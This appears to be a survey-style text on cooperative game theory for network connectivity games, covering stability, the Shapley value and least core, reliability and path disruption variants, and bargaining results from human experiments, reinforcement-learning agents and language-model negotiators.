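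Stability is much easier to analyse here than in the vertex connectivity game. Testing whether a division is stable means finding the winning coalition with the lowest total pay. Because every server has to be connected, this coalition is a minimum spanning tree, which can be built by repeatedly adding the lowest-paid link that does not close a cycle. In the vertex connectivity game, the same test requires solving a Steiner tree problem, which is hard because it also involves choosing which standard servers to include.

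### Wiretapping a hidden network

The least core of the spanning connectivity game also describes how to eavesdrop on a network. In *Wiretapping a hidden network*, Aziz, Lachish and colleagues (2009) study a game between a hider and a wiretapper. The hider secretly chooses a set of links that connects all the servers. The wiretapper taps one link and wins if the hider is using it. This resembles the path intercept game, but the hider chooses a whole network instead of a route.

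As in that game, the best tapping plans are the divisions in the least core, and the least-core value is the hider's chance of escaping.

To find that chance, take any set F of links and count the pieces the network would break into without them. The hider needs at least one fewer link from F than there are pieces. If the wiretapper taps a random link in F, the chance of success is therefore at least

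(number of pieces − 1) / (number of links in F).

Aziz and colleagues call this ratio the *cut-rate* of F and prove that the highest cut-rate of any set is the value of the game. In the ring of Example C, removing all six links leaves six pieces, so the wiretapper succeeds with probability 5/6. The least-core value is 1/6, half what it was when the players owned servers.

In some networks, the wiretapper has a choice of plans. Suppose servers 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and a detour runs from 1 to 2 through servers 4 and 5. The network has six links, and the hider can omit at most two. The hider can omit at most one of the three detour links, because omitting two would cut off server 4, server 5 or both. Removing all three detour links splits the network into three pieces, giving a cut-rate of 2/3. No set of links has a higher cut-rate.

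In the least core, all detour links get the same share and all triangle links get the same share, with each detour link getting at least as much as each triangle link. At one extreme, all six links get 1/6 each. At the other, the detour links get 1/3 each and the triangle links get nothing.

The nucleolus gives each detour link 2/9 and each triangle link 1/9. Under this plan, a hider who omits one link of each kind is caught with probability 6/9, and any other choice raises that to at least 7/9. Mistakes increase the hider's risk more under this plan than under any other. Aziz and colleagues show how to find this plan in polynomial time for any network, by sorting the links into layers and assigning each layer a whole-number multiple of the same amount.

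In this example, the Banzhaf index gives a finer ranking than the nucleolus, which gives the same share to all three triangle links. The index is 5/16 for each detour link, 4/16 for each of the two links to server 3, and 3/16 for the direct link between servers 1 and 2. The direct link is the easiest to replace, since messages can go around it through server 3 or along the detour.

### When servers cost money to use

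Aziz and Sørensen define a version with costs for any simple game. A coalition that can win earns the reward minus the cost of its cheapest way of winning, and any other coalition earns nothing. Servers that a coalition does not use cost nothing, and the payments are profits after costs.

Suppose that in Example A the reward is 1, servers c and d cost 0.25 each to use, and a and b cost nothing. Then a and b can earn 1 together, while a, c and d can earn only 0.5. The grand coalition earns 1, because it sends messages through b.

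In the core, a and b must get at least 1 together, which leaves nothing for c and d. Agents a, c and d must get at least 0.5 together, so a must get at least 0.5. Agent a can therefore get any amount from 0.5 to 1, and b gets the rest.

A veto agent does not always have to take the whole profit. Agent b can keep up to the amount it saves the group compared with the other route. If all four servers cost 0.1, the route through b is worth 0.8 and the route through c and d is worth 0.7, so b can keep at most 0.1. If the routes cost the same, a takes the whole profit again. If the route through c and d costs at least as much as the reward, a gains nothing by switching to it, and a and b can split the profit in any way.

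Under these costs, c and d lose nothing by staying available, so they continue to limit b's share. A cost of staying switched on, by contrast, could lead them to leave the network.

The game with costs is half of Example A plus half of a game in which a and b are both needed and c and d are useless. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging its values for those two games gives 13/24 to a, 9/24 to b and 1/24 each to c and d. Agent b gains from its rivals' costs, but the division is still outside the core because c and d get positive shares.

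Costs do not always create a core. If c and d cost 0.25 each in Example B, b can still earn 1 alone and c and d can earn 0.5 together, but all three can earn only 1. The least-core value falls from 1/2 to 1/4, with b getting 3/4. The smallest subsidy falls from 1 to 1/2. (The formula ε/(1 − ε) would give 1/3, but it applies only to simple games.)

With two primary servers, adding costs does not make the least core much harder to compute. The coalition with the most to gain is the route with the lowest total of pay and costs, so a shortest-path method can find it. Aziz and Sørensen gave a polynomial-time method for a version of this problem with links as players, which Nebel had conjectured to be hard in a 2010 thesis.

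### Sharing the cost of a tree

Minimum-cost spanning tree games sound similar to the spanning connectivity game, but their core is never empty. The players share a cost instead of a reward. Each player needs a connection to a common source, such as a power station, and each possible link has a price. A group's cost is the price of the cheapest tree that connects its members to the source without using anyone else's site.

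One stable way to divide the cost starts from the cheapest tree for all the players and charges each player for the first link on its path to the source. Suppose a group leaves and builds its own tree. If the other players kept the links they were paying for, each would still have a path to the source or to a member of the group. Those links and the group's tree would connect everyone, so their total cost must be at least that of the original tree. The group's tree therefore costs at least as much as its members were paying, so they gain nothing by leaving.

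This division can be stable without seeming fair. Suppose it costs 4 to connect one house to the source, 6 to connect another, and 1 to link the two houses. Together they can connect for 5. The rule charges the first house 4 and the second house 1, so the second gets all the savings.

Bachrach, Kash and Shah (2016), in *Agent Failures in Totally Balanced Games and Convex Games*, class these games as *totally balanced*, meaning that the core is non-empty for every group of players playing on its own. They credit the result to Granot and Huberman. The connectivity game lacks this guarantee because separate routes can each earn the same single reward, whereas in the tree game every player gets its own connection.

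Minimum-cost spanning tree games always have a non-empty core, but Faigle, Kern and Kuipers proved in 1998 that finding the nucleolus of such a game is NP-hard. The spanning connectivity game has an empty core unless some single link is essential, yet its nucleolus is quick to find.

### When agents can fail

*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* adds random failures to a simple game. Each agent survives with a known probability, independently of the others, and a coalition's value is the probability that its surviving members win:

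v_r(C) = Σ Pr(S | C) × v(S),

where the sum runs over every set S of members of C, and Pr(S | C) is the probability that exactly those members survive.

An unreliable backup can have the same effect as an expensive one. If c works half the time in Example A and the other servers never fail, the coalition of a, c and d is worth 0.5, and every coalition has the same value as when c and d cost 0.25 each. So the core again gives a between 1/2 and 1, and b's Shapley value is again 9/24 instead of 6/24.

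Agent b would therefore gain if c became less reliable, which could tempt b to sabotage c. In *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019) study how an attacker with a limited budget could lower a chosen player's Shapley value by changing how reliable the others are. In the games they examine for ranking people in social networks, removing other players never lowers the target's value. In Example A, however, a's Shapley value would fall from 7/12 to 1/3 if b's server stopped working, because a would then need both c and d.

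Failures can also create a core where there was none. Suppose each server in Example C works with probability p. A pair of agents connects the primary servers only if both their servers work, so its value is p². All three agents succeed if at least two of their servers work, so their value is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

In a core division, each of the three pairs must get at least p². Adding these conditions counts every agent's pay twice, so

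2(3p² − 2p³) ≥ 3p².

For any p above zero, this simplifies to p ≤ 3/4. An equal division then satisfies all three conditions, so the core is non-empty exactly when p is 3/4 or less.

| Chance that each server works | Value of all three | Value of a pair | A pair's pay under equal division | A pair's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.162 |
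| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.333 | −0.083 |

The third agent adds nothing to a pair when servers are certain to work, but it provides a backup when they can fail. Possible failures therefore make the group more stable, because a pair that drops the third agent loses that backup, but they also reduce the total the group has to share. The gain in stability is small when servers are reliable. If they work 99% of the time, a pair could still gain 0.31 by leaving.

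In Example B, the reward is still too small to satisfy both sides when servers can fail. If every server works with probability p, b alone is worth p, and c and d together are worth p². The three together are worth p + p² − p³, which is less than the p + p² needed to give both sides what they are worth separately, for any p above zero.

*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* gives an example in which adding one link makes an empty core non-empty. The network starts with two separate routes of two links each. The added link lets messages cross from the first half of one route to the second half of the other. The three links on this crossing route each work half the time, and the other two each work 10% of the time. The payments printed in the paper are not in the core, because they give one coalition 0.14875 when it could earn 0.1625 on its own. The core does include a payment of 0.09875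 to the added link and 0.05 to each of the other two links on the crossing route.

### Do more failures always mean more stability?

If a simple game has a non-empty core, it still has one when agents can fail. Bachrach, Kash and Shah prove a similar result for every totally balanced game. They choose a core division of the reward for each possible set of surviving agents, then pay each agent its average share over those sets. No coalition can expect to do better by leaving, because it could not do better with any set of survivors.

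Their paper also corrects a claim in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* that every non-convex game has an empty core under some pattern of failures. Example A is a counterexample. It is not convex, but it has a non-empty core whatever the failure rates.

However, if a game has a non-empty core only because its agents can fail, making them more likely to fail can empty it. Bachrach and colleagues found an example by simulating votes. Five agents have 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs 6 to win. The core is non-empty when the agents survive with probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 1, 1 and 0.5, but it becomes empty when the last agent's probability falls to 0.1.

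The reason is that agents 1 and 4 can no longer get enough. All five agents are now worth 0.676 together. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can earn 0.64, which leaves at most 0.036 for agent 4. Agents 2 to 5 can also earn 0.64, which leaves at most 0.036 for agent 1. Agents 1 and 4 would therefore get at most 0.072 between them, but they can earn 0.1 as a pair. The same can happen in a connectivity game, because a network with enough primary servers can reproduce any vote of this kind.

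Such cases seem to be exceptions. Bachrach and colleagues gave all the agents in random votes the same survival probability, and the core was non-empty more often as they lowered it. *Reliability Weighted Voting Games*, by Bachrach and Shah, also reports that stability rises on average as agents become more likely to fail. Both results come from weighted votes, so they are only indirect evidence about networks.

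Failures also make the game harder to compute. Even computing the value of one coalition is #P-hard in general, because that value is the probability that a network of unreliable parts stays connected. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* estimates the Shapley value without computing these probabilities. It samples random orders as before, but also decides at random which agents survive in each one. It needs the same number of samples as without failures.

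### Paying agents to break the connection

In *Path Disruption Games*, Bachrach and Porat (2010) study agents who want to stop an intruder from travelling between two points. The agents can place checkpoints at their own vertices, and a coalition wins if its checkpoints block every route. This is the dual of the game in which a coalition wins by connecting the two points.

In the dual of Example A, a wins alone, and b wins with either c or d. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index stay the same, because both are self-dual. The core becomes empty, because a could earn the whole reward alone, and b and c could also earn it together.

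An agent is a veto agent in the dual exactly when it could make the connection alone in the original game. *Cost of Stability and Least Core in Path-Disruption Games* (Persien, Rey and Rothe, 2016) shows that when agents own all the servers between s and t, the core is non-empty only if one of those servers links directly to both. In Example B, agent b can connect s and t alone, so the dual has a non-empty core, which gives b everything. Example C is its own dual, because any two agents can break the connection as well as make it.

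| Network | Least-core value for connecting | Least-core value for disconnecting |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0 | 1/2 |
| Example B | 1/2 | 0 |
| Example C | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When agents are paid to disconnect two primary servers, Persien and colleagues give the least-core value as 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of agents on the shortest route. The formula for connecting the servers is the same, but k is the size of the minimum vertex cut. Longer routes therefore make it harder to stabilise a group paid to disconnect the servers, just as extra routes do for a group paid to connect them.

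In Example A, the shortest route contains a and b, so k is 2. The least core of the dual gives a and b half the reward each and gives c and d nothing. In the core of the original game, b gets nothing.

The least core of a path disruption game can be computed in polynomial time. Aziz and Sørensen showed this with a method that repeatedly finds the cut with the lowest total payoff, disproving Bachrach and Porat's claim that the problem is NP-hard. They add that some problems about these games become NP-hard with more than two terminals, because finding the smallest cut becomes NP-hard.

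That warning applies if a coalition must separate every primary server from every other. In the dual of the connectivity game, it only has to cut one of them off from another. To find the lowest-paid coalition that can do this, fix one primary server, find the lowest-paid cut between it and each of the others, and take the lowest of these. The least core of the dual is therefore quick to compute with any number of primary servers, although Bachrach and colleagues proved that testing whether a division is in the ε-core of the original game is coNP-complete.

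A single cut may not be enough if checkpoints sometimes miss the intruder. *Network disconnection games* therefore values a coalition by the largest number of separate cuts it contains, since the intruder must cross a checkpoint in each one. The players in that game own links, but the same rule works for servers. In Example A, a alone forms one cut, and b and c together form another, so the full group is worth 2. The core is no longer empty, and its only division gives a and b a full reward each.

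## How people and learning agents have divided such rewards

In the two founding papers on connectivity games, Bachrach and colleagues proved which divisions of the reward are fair or stable under various definitions, but they ran no experiments to test whether real owners would agree to any of them. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people bargained in games with the same winning coalitions as a small network, although they never saw a network.

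### One bottleneck and several backups

In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining* (Murnighan and Roth, 1980), 250 male students bargained over shoes. One player in each group owned a right shoe, and the others each owned a left shoe. A single shoe was worthless, but a right shoe and at least one left shoe sold for 100 points. With three players, this is the game of x, y and z, with the right shoe as server x and the left shoes as y and z. Each extra player adds another backup in parallel.

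Ten groups of each size from three to seven took part. Half the groups could exchange written messages, while the rest could exchange only offers. Each group reached ten agreements, one per round. The players kept the same roles throughout and did not know when the game would end.

The core gives the veto player, who owns the right shoe, all 100 points. In a group of n players, the Shapley value gives the veto player 100 − 100/n, because he completes a pair unless he arrives first. The table compares these predictions with the veto player's average payoff.

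| Players | Without messages | With messages | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 100 |

In three-player groups without messages, the two players without veto power averaged 16.1 points each, close to their Shapley value of 16.7. With messages, they averaged about 21. None of the 100 agreements in three-player groups gave the veto player 99 points or more.

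Only 17 of the 500 agreements included the whole group. In a typical round, the veto player made a deal with one partner and everyone else got nothing, so the Shapley value described the average over many rounds but not the division in any one of them. On a network, the equivalent would be x paying y in some months and z in others, rather than paying both under a standing agreement.

The good fit is also only weak evidence that the players shared Shapley's idea of fairness. Murnighan and Roth tested another theory, Komorita's weighted probability model, which assumes that large coalitions are harder to organise than small ones. This model predicts the same payoffs as the Shapley value in these games, so the results fit both theories equally well.

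### When the backups can talk to each other

The argument for giving a veto agent everything depends on the other agents not joining forces. The students could send messages, and many used them to try to join forces. Owners of left shoes suggested to one another that they all hold out for equal shares.

Averaged over all group sizes, the veto player got 70.6 points in the first round whether or not messages were possible. By the tenth round, the average had risen to 86.8 without messages but only to 73.4 with them. The increase without messages is consistent with the backups repeatedly underbidding each other. It was largest in the seven-player groups, where the veto player's average rose from 73.0 to 99.6.

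In three-player groups, by contrast, the veto player's average rose only from 67.0 to 70.4 even without messages, so competition between the two backups did not come close to reducing their share to zero. An owner with a single rival may therefore keep a substantial share for longer than you would expect from the core.

Messages may have worked partly by making veto players more cautious. Veto players' demands rose over time when the other players could not communicate, but stayed level when the others could. In the five- and seven-player groups, the veto player also tended to earn less when the others exchanged more messages about cooperating against him, but there was no significant relationship in the other groups.

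Each combination of group size and message condition had only five groups. Messages had a statistically significant effect overall, but by group size the effect was significant only for seven players. The ten-point difference in three-player groups could therefore be due to chance. Murnighan and Roth also replaced four rounds in which a veto player had asked for very little, which slightly raises the averages they reported.

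*The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, supports the three-player result. They tested six combinations of what the players knew and whether they could send messages. The veto player averaged about 65 points, again close to the Shapley value and far from the core. Messages tended to reduce the veto player's payoff, which rose over time when players could not send them.

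*Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game* (1978) reports an experiment with 7 to 12 players in which the veto player averaged 89 points. This result doesn't favor the core over the Shapley value, which is between 85.7 and 91.7 for groups of this size. Three-player groups are a better test because the two predictions are 33 points apart.

It is unclear how far these results apply to companies that own servers. The students in the 1980 experiment bargained for points and received course credit for taking part. Companies with money at stake might bargain harder, but they would also have more time to organise against the owner of a bottleneck server and could sign contracts with one another.

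The Shapley value also has less support in games without a veto player, such as Examples B and C. Murnighan and Roth cite a 1976 study of such games by Kahan and Rapoport that found little support for it. Murnighan's study of four five-person games found that the Shapley value predicted the players' relative payoffs well but not the actual amounts.

### Dividing internet revenue

The internet has thousands of owners, and some researchers have proposed using the Shapley value to divide its profits. Internet providers currently settle payments through contracts between two companies. Ma, Chiu and colleagues argue in *Internet Economics* (2010) that these contracts encourage providers to choose routes selfishly and discourage some useful connections, which lowers total profits.

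For example, suppose delivering some traffic brings in 100 dollars and requires two providers. The first can hand the traffic over early, which costs it 5 dollars and the second 25, or carry it further, which costs each of them 10. If a contract gives each a fixed 50 dollars, the first earns 45 by handing the traffic over early and 40 by carrying it further. It will therefore hand the traffic over early, although this raises the total cost from 20 dollars to 30.

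Dividing the profit by Shapley value removes the first provider's incentive to hand traffic over early. Both providers are necessary, so each gets half of what is left after costs. The first provider now earns 35 dollars by handing over early and 40 dollars by carrying the traffic further, so it chooses the route with the lower combined cost.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. A provider's Shapley value rises when the coalitions that include it earn more, and its own routing does not affect what the others could earn without it. Ma and colleagues conclude that if all providers divided their profits this way, their selfish choices would lead to the best routes and connections for the whole network. This advantage is separate from fairness, and the connectivity game cannot show it because its agents have no costs and do not choose routes.

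The proposal in *Internet Economics* depends on someone enforcing the division across the whole network, which would be a large change from contracts between pairs of companies. Calculating the Shapley value requires every provider's revenues and costs, and an estimate of what each possible coalition could have earned. Providers would have reasons to misreport these figures, and no pair could settle a payment on their own.

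Enforcement also matters because the Shapley value is often outside the core, so some providers could gain by leaving the scheme. In *Interconnecting Eyeballs to Content*, Ma, Chiu and colleagues write that payment disputes have sometimes led providers to end peering arrangements, which made the network less well connected.

The work on internet providers is therefore an argument for imposing the Shapley value, but it gives no evidence that owners would agree to it without being made to.

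### Agents that learn to bargain

Computer simulations can run for far more rounds than experiments with students. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five artificial agents to form teams and divide a reward. Each agent learned by trial and error to increase its own earnings. The agents had different weights, averaging about 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win the reward.

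In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the team collected the reward and the game ended. If anyone refused, either another round began or the game ended with no reward for anyone. Only one team could be paid, so when two separate teams could both win, the reward went to whichever agreed first.

The agents trained for 500,000 games. Across 20 sets of weights, their average shares were strongly correlated with their Shapley values. The fit was worst when some agents were much more powerful than others. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts.

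This exception matters for networks, because a bottleneck is much more powerful than its backups. The fit improved when the researchers made the weights more similar, but most agents then had a Shapley value of about a fifth and received about a fifth, which an equal division would also have predicted.

A small neural network learned to predict the Shapley value accurately from examples, and telling the agents everyone's Shapley value did not change the pattern, so the deviation was not caused by difficulty in calculating it. The deviation seems to come from the bargaining rules or from the way the agents learned while their opponents were also changing.

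The researchers programmed a simple bot to make and judge offers in proportion to the agents' Shapley values. It earned 18.5% of the reward on average, less than the 20.3% a trained agent earned in the same position. A better bot might have matched the trained agent, since this one rejected half of the offers that gave it exactly its target share.

The bargaining procedure can also change the shares. The researchers calculated what perfectly rational agents with weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would earn if the threshold were 5 and they had ten rounds to agree. The two agents with weight 2 would get about 31.5% each and the others about 12.4% each, compared with Shapley values of 30% and 13.3%. A different number of rounds would give different shares.

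In another version, the agents moved around a grid and had to meet in marked areas to form a team. The agent with the highest weight earned less when it started further from these areas, because the others could reach a deal before it arrived. The value function does not include the advantage of starting closer. In a computer network, an owner who was slow to answer messages might similarly lose part of their share because others could reach a deal first.

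Almost all the games in these simulations had an empty core, because an agent would have a veto only if the other four had a total weight below 15, and their average total was about 24. It therefore remains unclear whether trained agents would let a bottleneck take the whole reward.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses a game with the same core and Shapley value as the game of x, y and z. It recommends the core for analysing whether a group of independently owned agents is stable, and the Shapley value for giving the agents feedback as they learn. The core shows who could gain by leaving, but it poorly predicted what Murnighan and Roth's three-player groups agreed to.

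Neural networks can also propose a division without any bargaining. Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Payoff Machines*, trained networks on voting games with precomputed solutions. On new games with 4 to 20 players, the average error in a player's share was about 0.018 for the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, and 0.030 for the least core. An equal share would be 0.25 with 4 players and 0.05 with 20, so errors of this size could matter to the players.

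The predictions were worst near points where a small change in the game abruptly changes the solution. Networks have such points too, for example when a new backup removes an agent's veto. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest extending their method to games on graphs but did not test it on any. Their study is about calculating a solution quickly and does not show whether agents would accept it.

### Language models as negotiators

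Owners might soon leave this kind of bargaining to language models. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a model each represent a different group. One copy chose a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

With majority voting, any two representatives could pass a plan, just as any two agents can win in Example C. When each representative had a veto, the three were like three essential servers in a line. The comparison is only partial because the representatives could not divide a reward however they liked.

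Ali first tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, in games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off than under the fallback. Requiring all three groups to agree protected the weakest group, but only 2 of 24 proposals passed. Both made every group better off.

A second set of games, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, showed why agreements failed. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan giving them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative proposed one giving them 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. The list also contained a plan giving them 57, 47 and 50, which would have given the first group more than the requested plan and every group more than the fallback.

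Two of the four plans in each game benefited all three groups, but only 6 of 60 games ended with one of them. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about as often as a proposer choosing at random would have put forward such a plan. Voters approved all 37 proposals that benefited everyone and blocked all 83 that would have hurt one group.

When three servers in a line are all essential, stability doesn't prevent agreement on a division, but Ali's results suggest that the owners' negotiators could still fail to agree. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better proposals.

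Another approach is to tell the models how to divide the reward. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompt language-model agents to estimate their contributions and then negotiate payments based on them. In their simplest example, one agent pays 1 to pull a lever so that another can escape and earn 10. The Shapley value gives each of them a net gain of 4.5. The researchers report that the prompts increased cooperation, but the results do not show how the agents would divide a reward without such prompts.

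The formula in the prompts is also not the Shapley value. It uses an agent's contribution to the full group in place of its contribution to each coalition, so averaging over coalitions changes nothing. For x, y and z, it would give x the whole reward and the other two nothing, which is the division in the core.

The choice of language model may also affect how rewards are divided. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that language models bargaining over supply-chain deals reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but that the split of the gains varied markedly with the company that made the model. Two owners with interchangeable servers might therefore get different shares if they used different models, although the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the nucleolus would all give them equal shares.
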